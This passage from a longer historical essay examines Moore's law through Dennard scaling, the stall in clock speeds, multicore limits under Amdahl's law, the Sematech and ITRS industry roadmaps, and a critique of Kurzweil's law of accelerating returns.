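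Mead had to keep explaining that Moore's law was not a law of physics. He called it a law about people, who will make the enormous effort that new chips require only if they believe it will succeed. His explanation may fit later decades, but it explains little of the growth before 1975. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone was planning a business around his predictions at the time. Belief also did not guarantee success. The industry had just been confident in CCD memories, but alpha particles erased the data stored in them.

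The earliest printed use of "Moore's law" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* comes from an article by John Linvill and Lester Hogan in the same issue of *Science* as Noyce's first article. Hogan had been one of the forecasters at the 1964 conference in New York. In a passage quoted in Barry Popik's *Moore's Law (1965, 1972?)* (2005), they wrote that a chip would hold 10 million components by 1985 if the industry stayed on the curve given by "Moore's law". That figure was about five times too high. In September Noyce wrote in *Scientific American* that there had been no "significant departure from Moore's law". Annual doubling from the 1975 chip would have required about 130,000 components by then, and Intel did not sell a DRAM of that size until 1979.

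## Dennard scaling, 1974 to about 2005: how smaller transistors gave faster computers

Moore forecast the number of components on a chip. For about 30 years, the transistor count was also a fair guide to a computer's speed, because smaller transistors switch faster. Moore had mentioned this in a single sentence in 1965. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how much faster transistors switch as they shrink, and how their power use changes. Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling. According to EEJournal, many articles wrongly credit Moore's law with the higher speed and lower power of each new generation of transistors.

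Designers also made processors faster by using the additional transistors for caches, which are small, fast memories on the processor, and for circuits that handle several instructions at once. In *CPU DB* (2012), Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues used a database of 790 processors to separate the effects of faster transistors and better designs. They found that the two had contributed about equally to performance gains since Intel's 80386 of 1985.

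### Shrinking lengths and voltages together

If engineers only shorten a transistor's channel, the drain's electric field reaches into the region that the gate should control, and the transistor turns on at too low a voltage. To avoid this, Dennard and his colleagues at IBM divided the voltages and all lengths, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by a factor κ. They multiplied the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by the same factor.

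Field strength is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and charge moves through the channel at the same speed. The channel is narrower by a factor of κ, so the current falls by the same factor. The remaining changes follow from standard formulas, where V is voltage, I is current and C is capacitance, the charge a part stores per volt.

| Quantity | Formula | Multiplied by | For κ = 1.4 |
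|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | length × width | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Capacitance | proportional to area / insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | V × C / I | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | V × I | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | V × I / area | 1 | 1 |

Each generation of manufacturing equipment makes transistors roughly 1.4 times smaller in length and width. Twice as many then fit in the same area, and each switches 1.4 times as fast, but the chip uses no more power and produces no more heat than before. If all the transistors are kept busy, the chip does about 2.7 times as much switching per second (1.4³).

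Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors of two sizes with κ = 5, a shrink of nearly five generations. The channel shortened from about 5 micrometres to 1. When they plotted the small transistor's current and voltage on scales reduced fivefold, its curves looked much like those of the large one. They attributed the exact match in current partly to luck. More accurate measurements showed that charge moved about 10 percent less easily in the small transistors.

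Shrinking did not make wires faster. A wire's cross-section shrinks by κ² but its length only by κ, so its resistance rises by κ. This cancels the benefit of its lower capacitance, so a signal takes as long to cross the shrunken wire as the original. Faster transistors would therefore spend more time waiting, relative to their speed, for signals from distant parts of the chip.

### House's 18 months

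Mollick found that many technical and popular publications described Moore's law as a doubling of chip performance every 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore said in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997). He attributed the figure to David House, who ran Intel's microprocessor business from 1978 to 1990. In remarks quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore recalled that House expected performance to double every 18 months because the number of transistors was doubling every two years and the transistors were also getting faster.

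House was a likely person to make that translation. At the Computer History Museum's *IEEE-SCV Life Member Affinity Panel* (2013), he described himself as a computer designer among physicists and chemists at Intel, where he represented the customer's side. But Moore credited House from memory, and prefaced the attribution with "I think". Microprocessor Report wrote in 2004 that people had instead simply split the difference between Moore's 12 and 24 months to get 18. Reports of a talk Moore gave in February 2003 also disagree about what House predicted. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) reports that he predicted computer performance, while eWeek reports that he predicted the number of transistors.

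Dennard's rule can give a doubling time for performance of exactly 18 months. Suppose the transistor count doubles every two years, and a new generation makes transistors 1.4 times (√2) faster every three years. The count then contributes half a doubling per year and the speed contributes a sixth. Together they make two-thirds of a doubling per year, or one every 18 months. If a new generation came every two years instead, performance would double every 16 months. It is unknown whether House did this calculation.

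The calculation overstates the gain from extra transistors because it assumes that twice as many do twice as much work. After correcting for manufacturing technology, Danowitz and colleagues found that performance rose in proportion to the transistor count raised to the power of 0.37, so doubling the count made a processor only about 29 percent faster.

Measured performance nevertheless came fairly close to House's figure of 18 months. In 2003, Moore put the actual doubling time at about 20 months. *Moore's Law in Practical Terms*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, put it at 26 months for desktop computers in the early 2000s. Danowitz and colleagues credit design and software with a hundredfold gain since the 80386. A similar gain from faster transistors would bring the total to roughly 10,000-fold in 25 years, or a doubling every 23 months. Doubling every 18 months would have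 produced a 100,000-fold gain.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor never switches off completely. Some current, called leakage, flows even when the gate voltage is zero, and it grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor turns on:

leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold / S).

S is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold. It depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size, so it does not shrink when the transistor does. Dennard and colleagues reported in 1974 that this was the one way their transistors failed to scale. Cooling the chip in proportion would have reduced S but upset the scaling of the current. They worried mainly about memory chips, which lose data if charge leaks away.

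A plausible value for S at room temperature is 0.1 volts. With a threshold of 2 volts, as in the larger of their transistors, leakage is then 10⁻²⁰ of the current at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, as in the smaller one, it is 1/10,000 of that current. Lowering the threshold to 0.29 volts, one more generation of scaling, multiplies leakage by about 14. Designers could therefore ignore leakage for many years and then had to deal with it within a few generations. They could no longer lower the threshold much, and lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold makes transistors slow.

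The consequences follow from the usual formula for the power a transistor uses in switching:

power ∝ C × V² × f,

where f is the clock frequency, the number of ticks per second that set the processor's pace. After a 1.4-fold shrink at fixed voltage, C falls to 0.71 and f rises to 1.4, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Twice as many transistors share the same area, and power per unit of area doubles. Even if the designers leave the clock where it was, power per unit of area rises 1.4-fold.

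The industry had never followed Dennard's rule closely. Danowitz and colleagues found that processors stayed at the then-standard 5 volts until features reached about 0.6 micrometres. Voltage then fell only with the square root of feature size, because higher voltages made gates faster and less sensitive to noise. Power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005, so the textbook account, in which it stayed constant until about 2005 and then suddenly rose, is wrong. Chips of the 1980s ran so cool that manufacturers had a large margin for extra heat, which they used up by about 2005.

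Manufacturers also used up this margin by raising clock frequencies faster than transistors improved. They did this by dividing each instruction's work into more, shorter steps, a technique called pipelining. The 80386 had two steps and the last Pentium 4 design had more than 30. Between these two designs, features shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and clock frequency rose 200-fold. By the formula, power per unit of area should have risen 200-fold. Designers kept the increase far below that with measures such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

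### The end of rising clock speeds

Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971. Its Pentium 4 reached 2.0 gigahertz in August 2001 and 3.2 gigahertz in November 2003, according to Coding Horror. That is a 4,300-fold increase in 32 years, or a doubling every 32 months on average. Clock speeds flattened in the mid-1980s and then almost doubled every two years in the 1990s.

An Intel forecast from 1989 shows how poorly a transistor trend predicts speed. Using 20 years of data, Intel projected that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million transistors, close to the forecast. But within about a year the clock speed forecast was too low by a factor of eight, because Intel's designers had chosen to pursue clock speed.

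Moore warned about power in his 2003 talk, saying, "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop." In InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay ‘Forever’*, he called supply voltage the key to leakage and noted that it had already fallen from 12 volts to nearly 2. He still thought another decade of Moore's law was "probably straightforward". That forecast was about transistors and was broadly right, but clock speeds stopped rising in 2004.

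In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related server chip. It turned instead to chips with two cores, each a complete processor. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (Giasemis, 2025) dates the plateau in clock rates to the same year. Danowitz and colleagues put its start at about 2000, and their data show no recovery by 2012. At the earlier average pace, clock rates would have passed 25 gigahertz by then.

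Individual transistors continued to get faster, but clock speeds stalled, partly because designers went back to shorter pipelines, which do more work per tick and waste less energy. Single cores also continued to improve at a given clock speed and cache size, though by less than test scores suggest. Better compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, raised the score of one test program 18-fold on unchanged hardware.

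Transistor counts grew throughout, from 125 million in the Pentium 4 of 2004 to Mack's figure of 10 billion for 2015, an 80-fold increase. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, decades of added transistors would eventually have melted the chip. That is persuasive for chips whose transistors all switch at ever higher speeds. But manufacturers found they could keep adding transistors after the scaling ended if they held the clock speed steady and left parts of the chip idle. In 2004, when some people took Intel's retreat for the death of Moore's law, Microprocessor Report replied that multicore chips would have even more transistors.

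### What several cores can recover

Chip designers also had reasons other than heat to use several cores. Anant Agrawal, who managed processor design at Sun Microsystems, recalled on the Computer History Museum panel that Sun moved its designs to multicore from the late 1990s because it expected customers to process large amounts of data in parallel. For such work, doubling the transistors in a single core makes it perhaps 30 or 40 percent faster, while using those transistors for a second core can double the output.

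Programs that must do one thing after another gain much less. If a share p of a program's running time can be spread over n cores, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

According to Amdahl's law, adding cores does not shorten the part of a program that cannot run in parallel, so with enough cores that part takes up nearly all the running time.

| Cores | Half the work is parallel | 90 percent | 99 percent |
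|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 13.9 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 72 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Before 2004, a faster clock sped up existing programs without any work by their programmers. Afterwards, programmers had to rewrite their software to benefit from additional cores, and in some tasks little of the work could be split among them.

Other tasks divide very well among many processors, and for these it is fair to say that parallel chips recovered much of the loss. Fortune (2015) lists climate and seismic simulations and trading desks' random-sampling calculations among the jobs that graphics processors handle much better than ordinary processors. Giasemis ran software for tracking particles at the CERN physics laboratory entirely on graphics processors, which suit the task because it involves many separate collisions. Training AI models is also highly parallel.

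Energy limits even perfectly parallel work. The energy for one switching operation is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared (C × V²). Under Dennard's rule, it falls 2.7-fold with each 1.4-fold shrink, but at fixed voltage it falls only 1.4-fold. Shrinking alone then lets a chip with a fixed power budget do only 1.4 times as much work each generation, however many cores it has.

Measurements of whole computers show a slowdown of this kind. Koomey and three colleagues reported in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s, a trend now known as Koomey's law. The trend began before the first chip, so Dennard scaling cannot explain all of it, but it fits Dennard scaling well in the chip era, since a 2.7-fold gain every two to three years means a doubling every 1.4 to 2.1 years. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the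 data and found that after 2000 the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years, which reduced the growth in efficiency from about 83-fold per decade to about 14-fold.

A doubling of efficiency every 2.6 years is still faster than shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage would achieve. With a new generation every two years, that would double efficiency about every four. Better design and any remaining reductions in voltage must have made up the difference. Design can bring rapid gains for a while. AMD, a rival of Intel, reported in 2020 that its laptop processors had become 31.7 times as efficient in six years, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey checked the data and credited improved design and optimization. The figure covers only one company's products, measured against a target the company had set itself, so it does not show that the whole industry had returned to its old pace.

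## The industry roadmaps, 1983 to 2016: planning by the law

In the late 1970s, most American chip companies took Moore's law as reassurance that progress would continue, but did not plan by it. By the mid-1990s, the American industry was working to a published technology roadmap, a timetable of transistor sizes and memory capacities for the next 15 years, with a rate of progress based on the law. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) describes a roadmap as the result of cooperative planning, in which an industry agrees on performance targets, possible ways to meet them, and a common path for research.

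### Four times the memory every three years

The change started with competition from Japan. From 1976 to 1979, five Japanese electronics companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi, worked with their government on a joint programme to improve chip manufacturing. They concentrated on DRAMs, memory chips that sold in huge numbers and differed so little between makers that customers chose by price and quality. The companies planned by the rule that the capacity of a memory chip should quadruple every three years, not by Moore's law.

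Steps of four suit DRAMs because both halves of an address, the row and the column, enter the chip through the same pins. One extra pin doubles the number of rows and also the number of columns. As a growth rate, the rule is faster than Moore's:

doubling time = 3 years × (log 2 / log 4) = 1.5 years.

Quadrupling every three years means 100-fold growth over ten years, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two years. The rule also fitted the market. American companies brought out the first 16-kilobit DRAMs in 1976, and Intel had a one-megabit chip by 1985, three quadruplings in nine years.

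Japanese companies took the lead with the 64-kilobit generation of DRAMs by improving their previous designs. Most American makers instead tried new techniques that they would need for the following generation, ran into problems, and reached the market almost two years after the Japanese. By 1983 Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world DRAM market. Mollick argues that delays by the few companies able to make a new memory chip had previously held up the whole generation, but that a late company now lost its customers to a foreign rival.

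According to the historian Christophe Lécuyer, Moore responded in 1983 by setting Intel the Japanese pace of a fourfold increase every three years. This revision of his law amounts to a doubling every 18 months, though Moore later insisted that he had never said 18 months. In 1985 Intel drew up a roadmap and overlapped its design teams, so that one could start on the next generation before another had finished the current one. If a chip takes five years to develop and a new one is due every three, a single team falls two years further behind with each generation, while two staggered teams can finish a chip every two and a half years.

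Intel left the DRAM business in the same year, so it applied the new pace mostly to processors, which did not keep up. Their transistor count doubled about every 25 months, from 275,000 in the 80386 in 1985 to 42 million in the Pentium 4 in 2000. If the count had quadrupled every three years, the Pentium 4 would have had about 280 million. Moore may have meant the pace more for manufacturing technology than for the count on any one product, but the gap is a first sign that adopting a growth rate is not enough for a company to achieve it.

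### A date that everyone believes

One company can set its own targets, but it can't make a new generation of chips alone. It needs lithography machines that print finer lines, coatings that respond to the new light, more accurate masks, purer materials and instruments that can find smaller defects. Different suppliers develop these, often over many years, and none is much use without the others. The generation therefore arrives when the last of them is ready:

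date of the new generation = the latest of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ,

where t₁ to tₙ are the dates on which the n suppliers finish.

A supplier that finishes two years before the others has spent its money too soon, while one that finishes two years late holds everyone up and may lose the business. Each supplier therefore does best by aiming for the date when it expects the others to be ready. If they all expect 1995, they have reason to pay for the research that makes 1995 possible, but if they all expect 1998, nobody gains by being ready in 1995. Within the range of dates that engineers can meet, the date depends on what the suppliers expect of each other.

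Chip companies have another reason to hurry, because the first to sell a new generation can charge high prices until its rivals catch up. Each company would therefore like to release its chips early and have its rivals delayed.

Even when companies agree on a date, a new generation of chips can fail because one technology isn't ready. If 11 technologies each independently have a 90 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 11 will be ready is only 31 percent (0.9¹¹). A roadmap can improve those odds by showing years in advance which technology is missing, so that companies and governments can put more research into it. Flamm describes Moore's prediction as a way of coordinating equipment makers, materials suppliers, chip companies and their customers, informally at first and formally later.

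### Sematech and the first national roadmaps

In 1987 a board advising the US Defense Department warned that the decline of American chipmakers threatened national security. The government agreed to pay half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of American chip companies with a budget of $200 million a year. Sematech turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, although NEC had a factory in the United States (Flamm 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*). Competitors that jointly decide when to introduce new technology would normally draw antitrust scrutiny, but a 1980s law gave registered research consortia limited immunity.

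Sematech began with about 30 planning workshops from 1987 to 1988. Spencer and Seidel (2004), who both worked there, describe them in *International Technology Roadmaps*. Spencer ran the consortium from 1992. The lithography group realised that new exposure machines took so long to develop that companies had to decide almost at once what they would need in 1993. Its options for printing 0.35-micrometre features included X-rays. The industry instead extended the use of its existing light source, but did not decide to do so until 1994.

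A more ambitious plan had less success. In April 1991 nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government met to consider whether American firms could make a one-gigabit static memory chip, a faster type than DRAM, by 2000. This goal was about one generation ahead of the forecasts. Spencer and Seidel report that people in the industry generally felt they could speed up the technology, but that there were doubts about whether doing so would pay.

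The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, then took over the planning, with Moore as chairman of its technology committee. In November 1992, about 200 people met in Irving, Texas, and worked in 11 groups to determine what the next five generations would need. The table shows part of the framework they started from.

| Start of production | Smallest feature (micrometres) | DRAM capacity | DRAM chip area (mm²) | Processing cost per cm² |
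|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.5 | 16 megabits | 132 | $4.00 |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 megabits | 200 | $3.90 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 megabits | 320 | $3.80 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 gigabit | 500 | $3.70 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 gigabits | 700 | $3.60 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 gigabits | 1,000 | $3.50 |

The capacities follow the Japanese rule exactly. The last column restores cost, which popular versions of the law had dropped. Leaving aside faulty chips and packaging, the silicon for one megabit would cost 33 cents in 1992 and about a fifth of a cent in 2007, a fall of some 29 percent a year. The planners gave each group a budget as well as a deadline by dividing the processing cost among the technologies, with 35 percent for lithography and 25 percent for etching and metal layers.

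When they updated the roadmap in 1994, the organisers defined Moore's law as a fourfold increase in complexity every three years and assumed that it would hold until 2010. Many experts objected that this would be extremely difficult, but the group could not agree on when growth would slow or by how much, so it kept the law. Experts could evidently plan by the law while doubting it, because they needed a common date as much as anyone else and the old rate was the only one everybody could settle on.

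The roadmap soon affected where money went. Sematech organised its programmes by the roadmap's headings, and the US government used it to help set research priorities. Producing it cost about $1 million a year. Spencer and Seidel thought this worthwhile, though they conceded that every roadmap is out of date, and by definition incorrect, as soon as it is written.

### Two years instead of three

When Spencer took over Sematech in 1992, the consortium set out to shorten the interval between process nodes (generations of chip manufacturing) from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still had three-year intervals, but by the time it came out, the 250-nanometre node was already arriving a year early. The 1997 edition planned two-year intervals from then on.

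The 1994 roadmap's date for the node was wrong, so this was not a simple self-fulfilling prediction in which companies aimed for the published date and met it. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Was Moore’s Law Inevitable?*, quotes Moore's explanation that companies recognised the three-year pace and moved to two years "to get a bit ahead of the competition". Each company could see from the shared schedule what its rivals were planning, and therefore what it had to beat.

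Flamm gives part of the credit to Sematech and part to competition. In his data, quality-adjusted DRAM prices fell by 8 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 53 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. For microprocessors, the annual decline grew from 40 to 62 percent. But the prices of diodes and other simple parts, which do not depend on the newest manufacturing technology, also went from rising by 4 percent a year to falling by 9 percent, so something besides the shorter intervals must have pushed prices down across the industry. Flamm also helped to shape the government's support for opening Sematech to foreign companies, so he is not a detached judge of the policy.

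Federal funding ended in 1996, and in 1998 Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the United States in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. AAAS's *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier* gives a technical reason for the expansion. Planners had calculated that by 2005 the insulating layer under a transistor's gate would be 0.3 nanometres thick, a single layer of the material. Nearly every part of the transistor except the silicon wafer would need replacing. The partners funded groups of universities to work on the problem, and by 2003 leading companies had new transistors in their laboratories. Engineers learned of the obstacle years before they had to build a chip affected by it, which is probably the clearest benefit of the roadmaps.

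By 2004 about 1,000 people were contributing to the ITRS. Doering describes their method in *Future Prospects for Moore's Law*. Each year they extrapolated recent trends in hundreds of technical quantities 15 years ahead, and marked each value with a colour for the risk that nobody would find a way to reach it. Writers sometimes cited the roadmap as expert evidence that Moore's law would continue. That argument is circular, because the contributors extrapolated the trend first and then asked what it would take to stay on it, so most of the roadmap's independent information was in the colours.

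The targets also allow a test, because they covered many quantities and the industry treated all of them as goals. Feature sizes shrank faster than planned. The 1992 roadmap's target for 2007 was 0.10 micrometres, but Doering's company, Texas Instruments, already had 90-nanometre (0.09-micrometre) technology in 2004.

Clock speeds at first rose faster than the roadmap projected, then stalled. According to Design & Reuse, the 1999 roadmap projected processor speeds of 2.9 gigahertz in 2003, 3.5 in 2004 and 4.15 in 2005. Intel was selling a 3.2-gigahertz Pentium 4 by the end of 2003, but heat limited the series to 3.8 gigahertz, and the industry missed the 2005 target.

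Memory fell behind for a different reason. Doering reports that DRAM capacity had been quadrupling every three years, with larger chips and smaller components contributing almost equally. By 2004 the chips had essentially stopped growing, far short of the 1,000 square millimetres planned for 2007. Further increases in capacity then depended on smaller components alone. With a new node every two years, each doubling the density, capacity quadrupled every four years. Over 15 years, that rate gives 180-fold growth, compared with 1,000-fold under the roadmap's rule.

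Companies repeatedly called for a return to longer intervals between generations, which would have given them more time to recover the cost of each one. Flamm notes that these calls had no effect. Any company that slowed down risked falling behind rivals that did not.

The ITRS ended in 2016, and a roadmap for devices and systems replaced it. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) reports that the industry's products were by then developing in different technical directions, which left less for a common schedule to cover. Rising research and factory costs had also made each step harder to pay for.

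### What people in the industry believed

Historians and journalists mostly quote executives and prominent researchers. Moore said in 1996 that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they left the curve, and added, "So it sort of drives itself." Raj Gupta, who ran the materials supplier Rohm and Haas, said he learned from the roadmap how well new materials had to perform and by what date. Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Bell Laboratories joked that instead of asking researchers for a surprising discovery, managers now told a thousand of them to double microprocessor performance in 18 months or be fired.

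These people agree that the industry planned by the trend, but they say much less about how long they expected it to last. Electronic News' *Intel* (2004) reported that Paolo Gargini of Intel, who chaired the ITRS, was confident in July 2004 that the industry could stay on Moore's law "for at least the next 15 to 20 years". Intel had cancelled the successor to the Pentium 4 two months earlier because of heat. Both Gargini and Moore had reasons to sound sure, because they were describing roadmaps they had led.

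Other insiders expected an early end. Kelly mentions IBM scientists who gave the law ten more years in 1978 and another ten in 1988. Moore thought it would end at 250 nanometres, a size the industry passed in 1997. Khan traces such failed predictions back to the 1960s. Khan also used interviews and archives to study the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which chip companies set up to find a replacement for the silicon transistor. Companies certain that the trend would continue would probably not have funded that research. The evidence suggests strong confidence in the next generation or two and far less agreement about anything later. It is harder to tell from managers' remarks what ordinary process engineers thought.

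### What kept the pace steady

Some writers think the trend comes from the technology itself. Ceruzzi (2005), in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, cites it as support for the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts. Kelly partly agrees. He argues that belief cannot explain a curve that began before anyone had noticed it, and that if belief were enough, investors could have produced the same growth in batteries. But he accepts that money and competition set the doubling time.

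The early history supports Kelly's first argument. Chips improved fastest before 1975, and Moore's forecast probably became widely known only through Noyce's 1977 articles. Japanese companies then achieved similar growth under a different rule. Dennard scaling helps explain why, since every company that shrank its transistors got a better product, whatever it believed. But physics does not determine when each improvement arrives. The move from three years to two happened because people decided to try it.

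David Brock and Arnold Thackray treat Moore's law as a human construct that engineers and companies made and kept going. That is true, but it would be equally true if the doubling time had been five years. Cyrus Mody treats the law more specifically as a social convention, and the title of his chapter, *Moore's Regula*, uses the Latin word for a rule. People follow a convention because others do, as drivers keep to one side of the road, and which side they choose matters less than that they all choose the same one.

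A convention explains the Japanese case well. American and Japanese companies followed different rules until Moore adopted his competitors' rule in 1983, and ten years later it appeared in the American roadmap as Moore's law. A convention also explains the doubters of 1994, because people can follow one without believing that it describes anything. It explains poorly why companies broke it, since a chip company could gain a great deal by reaching the next node a year early, whereas a driver gains nothing by being the first to change sides of the road.

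The most popular explanation for the law's persistence is that it was a self-fulfilling prophecy, a view supported by both Mollick and Robert Schaller, a historian of the roadmaps. Misa (2019) gives a strong version in *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)*, arguing that cooperation and synchronised research sustained the law for three decades from 1975. But Sematech held its first workshops in 1987 and the national roadmap dates from 1992, so formal cooperation across the American industry covers little more than half of that period. Schaller (2001) makes a more modest claim in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, where he treats the roadmap as one important element of a wider arrangement with technological, economic and institutional roots.

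A prophecy is self-fulfilling only if the outcome would have been different without the belief. That is plausible for suppliers in the 1990s, because they had to choose a date and could not sensibly do so alone. But the industry missed its targets for clock speed and chip size, even though it had published them in the same way as the targets it met. Belief apparently helped companies choose among dates that were technically possible and affordable, but did not help them meet targets that were impossible or too expensive.

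Lécuyer sees the law as a managerial and competitive tool, which Moore used to make Intel keep up with Japan and later stay ahead. This view best explains the changes of pace. Moore revised the rate in 1983 because competitors were faster, and companies shortened the intervals in the 1990s to beat each other. But much of the evidence comes from a single company with unusual resources. The view also explains Intel's hurry better than it explains why Intel's suppliers were ready.

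The slowdown of the 2010s tests all of these accounts. The ITRS continued until 2016, companies still wanted to be first, and Intel's managers still had good reason to use the law as a target, yet the doubling time grew longer. According to Khan, the companies, government agencies and scientists looking for a successor to the silicon transistor had not found one by 2017, even though they had built a new institution for the purpose. Some people kept the law by changing its meaning. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) argues that the law cannot end, because its definition changes as the industry does. This preserves the name, but planners can't use such a law to predict when the next machine will arrive.

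## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns: the claim extended to all computing

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil treated Moore's law as one episode in a longer trend. He argued that computing had improved exponentially since the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census and would keep improving exponentially after chips stopped. He also thought technology in general followed the same law.

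### From transistors to calculations per dollar

Kurzweil openly switched from counting components to measuring the price of computing, a change other writers had made gradually and often without noticing. He thought counting transistors was too narrow because it leaves out improvements in computer design, so he used calculations per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. This let him plot machines with and without chips on the same graph.

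Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They span five technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, machines built from relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. When one approaches its limit, engineers turn to another, and growth continues. By his count, this had already happened at least four times. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth paradigm.

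On a logarithmic scale his points bend upwards instead of forming a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Under Kurzweil's law, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, and would reach about four months in 2100.

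Kurzweil's explanation of the one-year figure contains a mistake. He wrote that when the number of transistors doubles, the circuits also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples every two years. Under Dennard scaling, the circuits run only 1.4 times as fast, so computing power doubles every 16 months at best.

He went on to apply the law to DNA sequencing, communications and biological evolution, on the grounds that each builds on its own earlier results. The overall rate of technical progress, he claimed, doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The arithmetic works if each decade counts at the rate reached by its end:

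10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Kurzweil could measure progress in computing by price and speed, but progress in technology as a whole has no unit. For that he had a list of milestones, including the first cells, the wheel and the World Wide Web, and nobody can check a doubling time against such a list. His most famous conclusion, the Singularity, nevertheless depends on this broader kind of progress. The Singularity is a period of change so fast that it breaks with all earlier human history, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes him as treating it as inevitable.

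### Why the growth rate should rise

Kurzweil's mechanism is feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design better ones. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = C₁ × W and dW/dt = C₂ × V, so dW/dt = C₁C₂ × W.

This gives ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To make the rate itself rise, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, which also grows exponentially:

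dW/dt = C₂ × N × V = C₁C₂N × W.

The growth rate is now C₁C₂N, so it rises as fast as spending does.

The acceleration therefore depends entirely on growing spending and the assumption that improvements never get harder to find. If they do get harder to find, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to N × √V, constant spending produces only quadratic growth. Exponentially growing spending produces ordinary exponential growth, at a constant rate twice that of the spending. The chip industry's history looks more like this version, because research and factory costs rose for decades while the doubling time grew longer.

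Kurzweil anticipated the objection that exponential growth runs out of resources, as rabbits in Australia eventually ran out of food and space. He replied that technological growth depends on better tools and human ingenuity, which he considered practically unlimited for the coming century. But his equations also depend on spending, and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) he put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. Spending on that scale can outgrow the economy only by taking an ever larger share of it.

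### Disks, optical fibre and networks

Kurzweil presented trends in other technologies as further evidence. The internet had grown from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later, doubling every year in both periods. At that pace, connected machines would have outnumbered people within another seven years. He also wrote that the power of wireless communication doubled every 10 to 11 months, but did not define "power".

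Kurzweil's figure for miniaturisation, a 5.6-fold reduction in length per decade, adds little to Moore's law, because it allows about 31 (5.6²) times as many parts in the same area each decade, or a doubling about every two years.

Engineers have named similar rules after people in their own fields. Kryder's law concerns the density of magnetic storage, as on hard disks, and Keck's law concerns the capacity of optical fibre. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review surveyed these rules in *How far can we push computing?*. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), the survey found that progress under Kryder's law had become very slow and that progress under Keck's law was levelling off. It also found that Moore's law had slowed and that Koomey's law, on computations per joule, had begun to slow.

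Fundamental physics does not explain the slowdown. Energy is the closest to its physical limit, but the survey found that chips still use almost six orders of magnitude more than the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, which leaves room for nearly 20 more doublings in efficiency. The survey also reported that six of the largest data-centre companies would spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice their 2025 record. In Kurzweil's equations, doubling spending doubles the growth rate. So far, however, the money has mostly bought more machines, though one year is a short test.

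An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that disks, whose surfaces contain no transistors, improved quickly because cheap processors created demand for magnetic recording. Scientists had understood the technology long before the transistor, but few people needed it. Once the demand existed, engineers moved from tape to coated cylinders and disks. If that is right, disks and fibre are poor evidence for a general law of technology, because their growth shares a cause with the growth of chips. The essay's optimistic view is that people will keep removing bottlenecks for profit after transistors stop shrinking, but the state of disks and fibre in 2026 gives this view little support.

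### Growth in chips, systems and users at once

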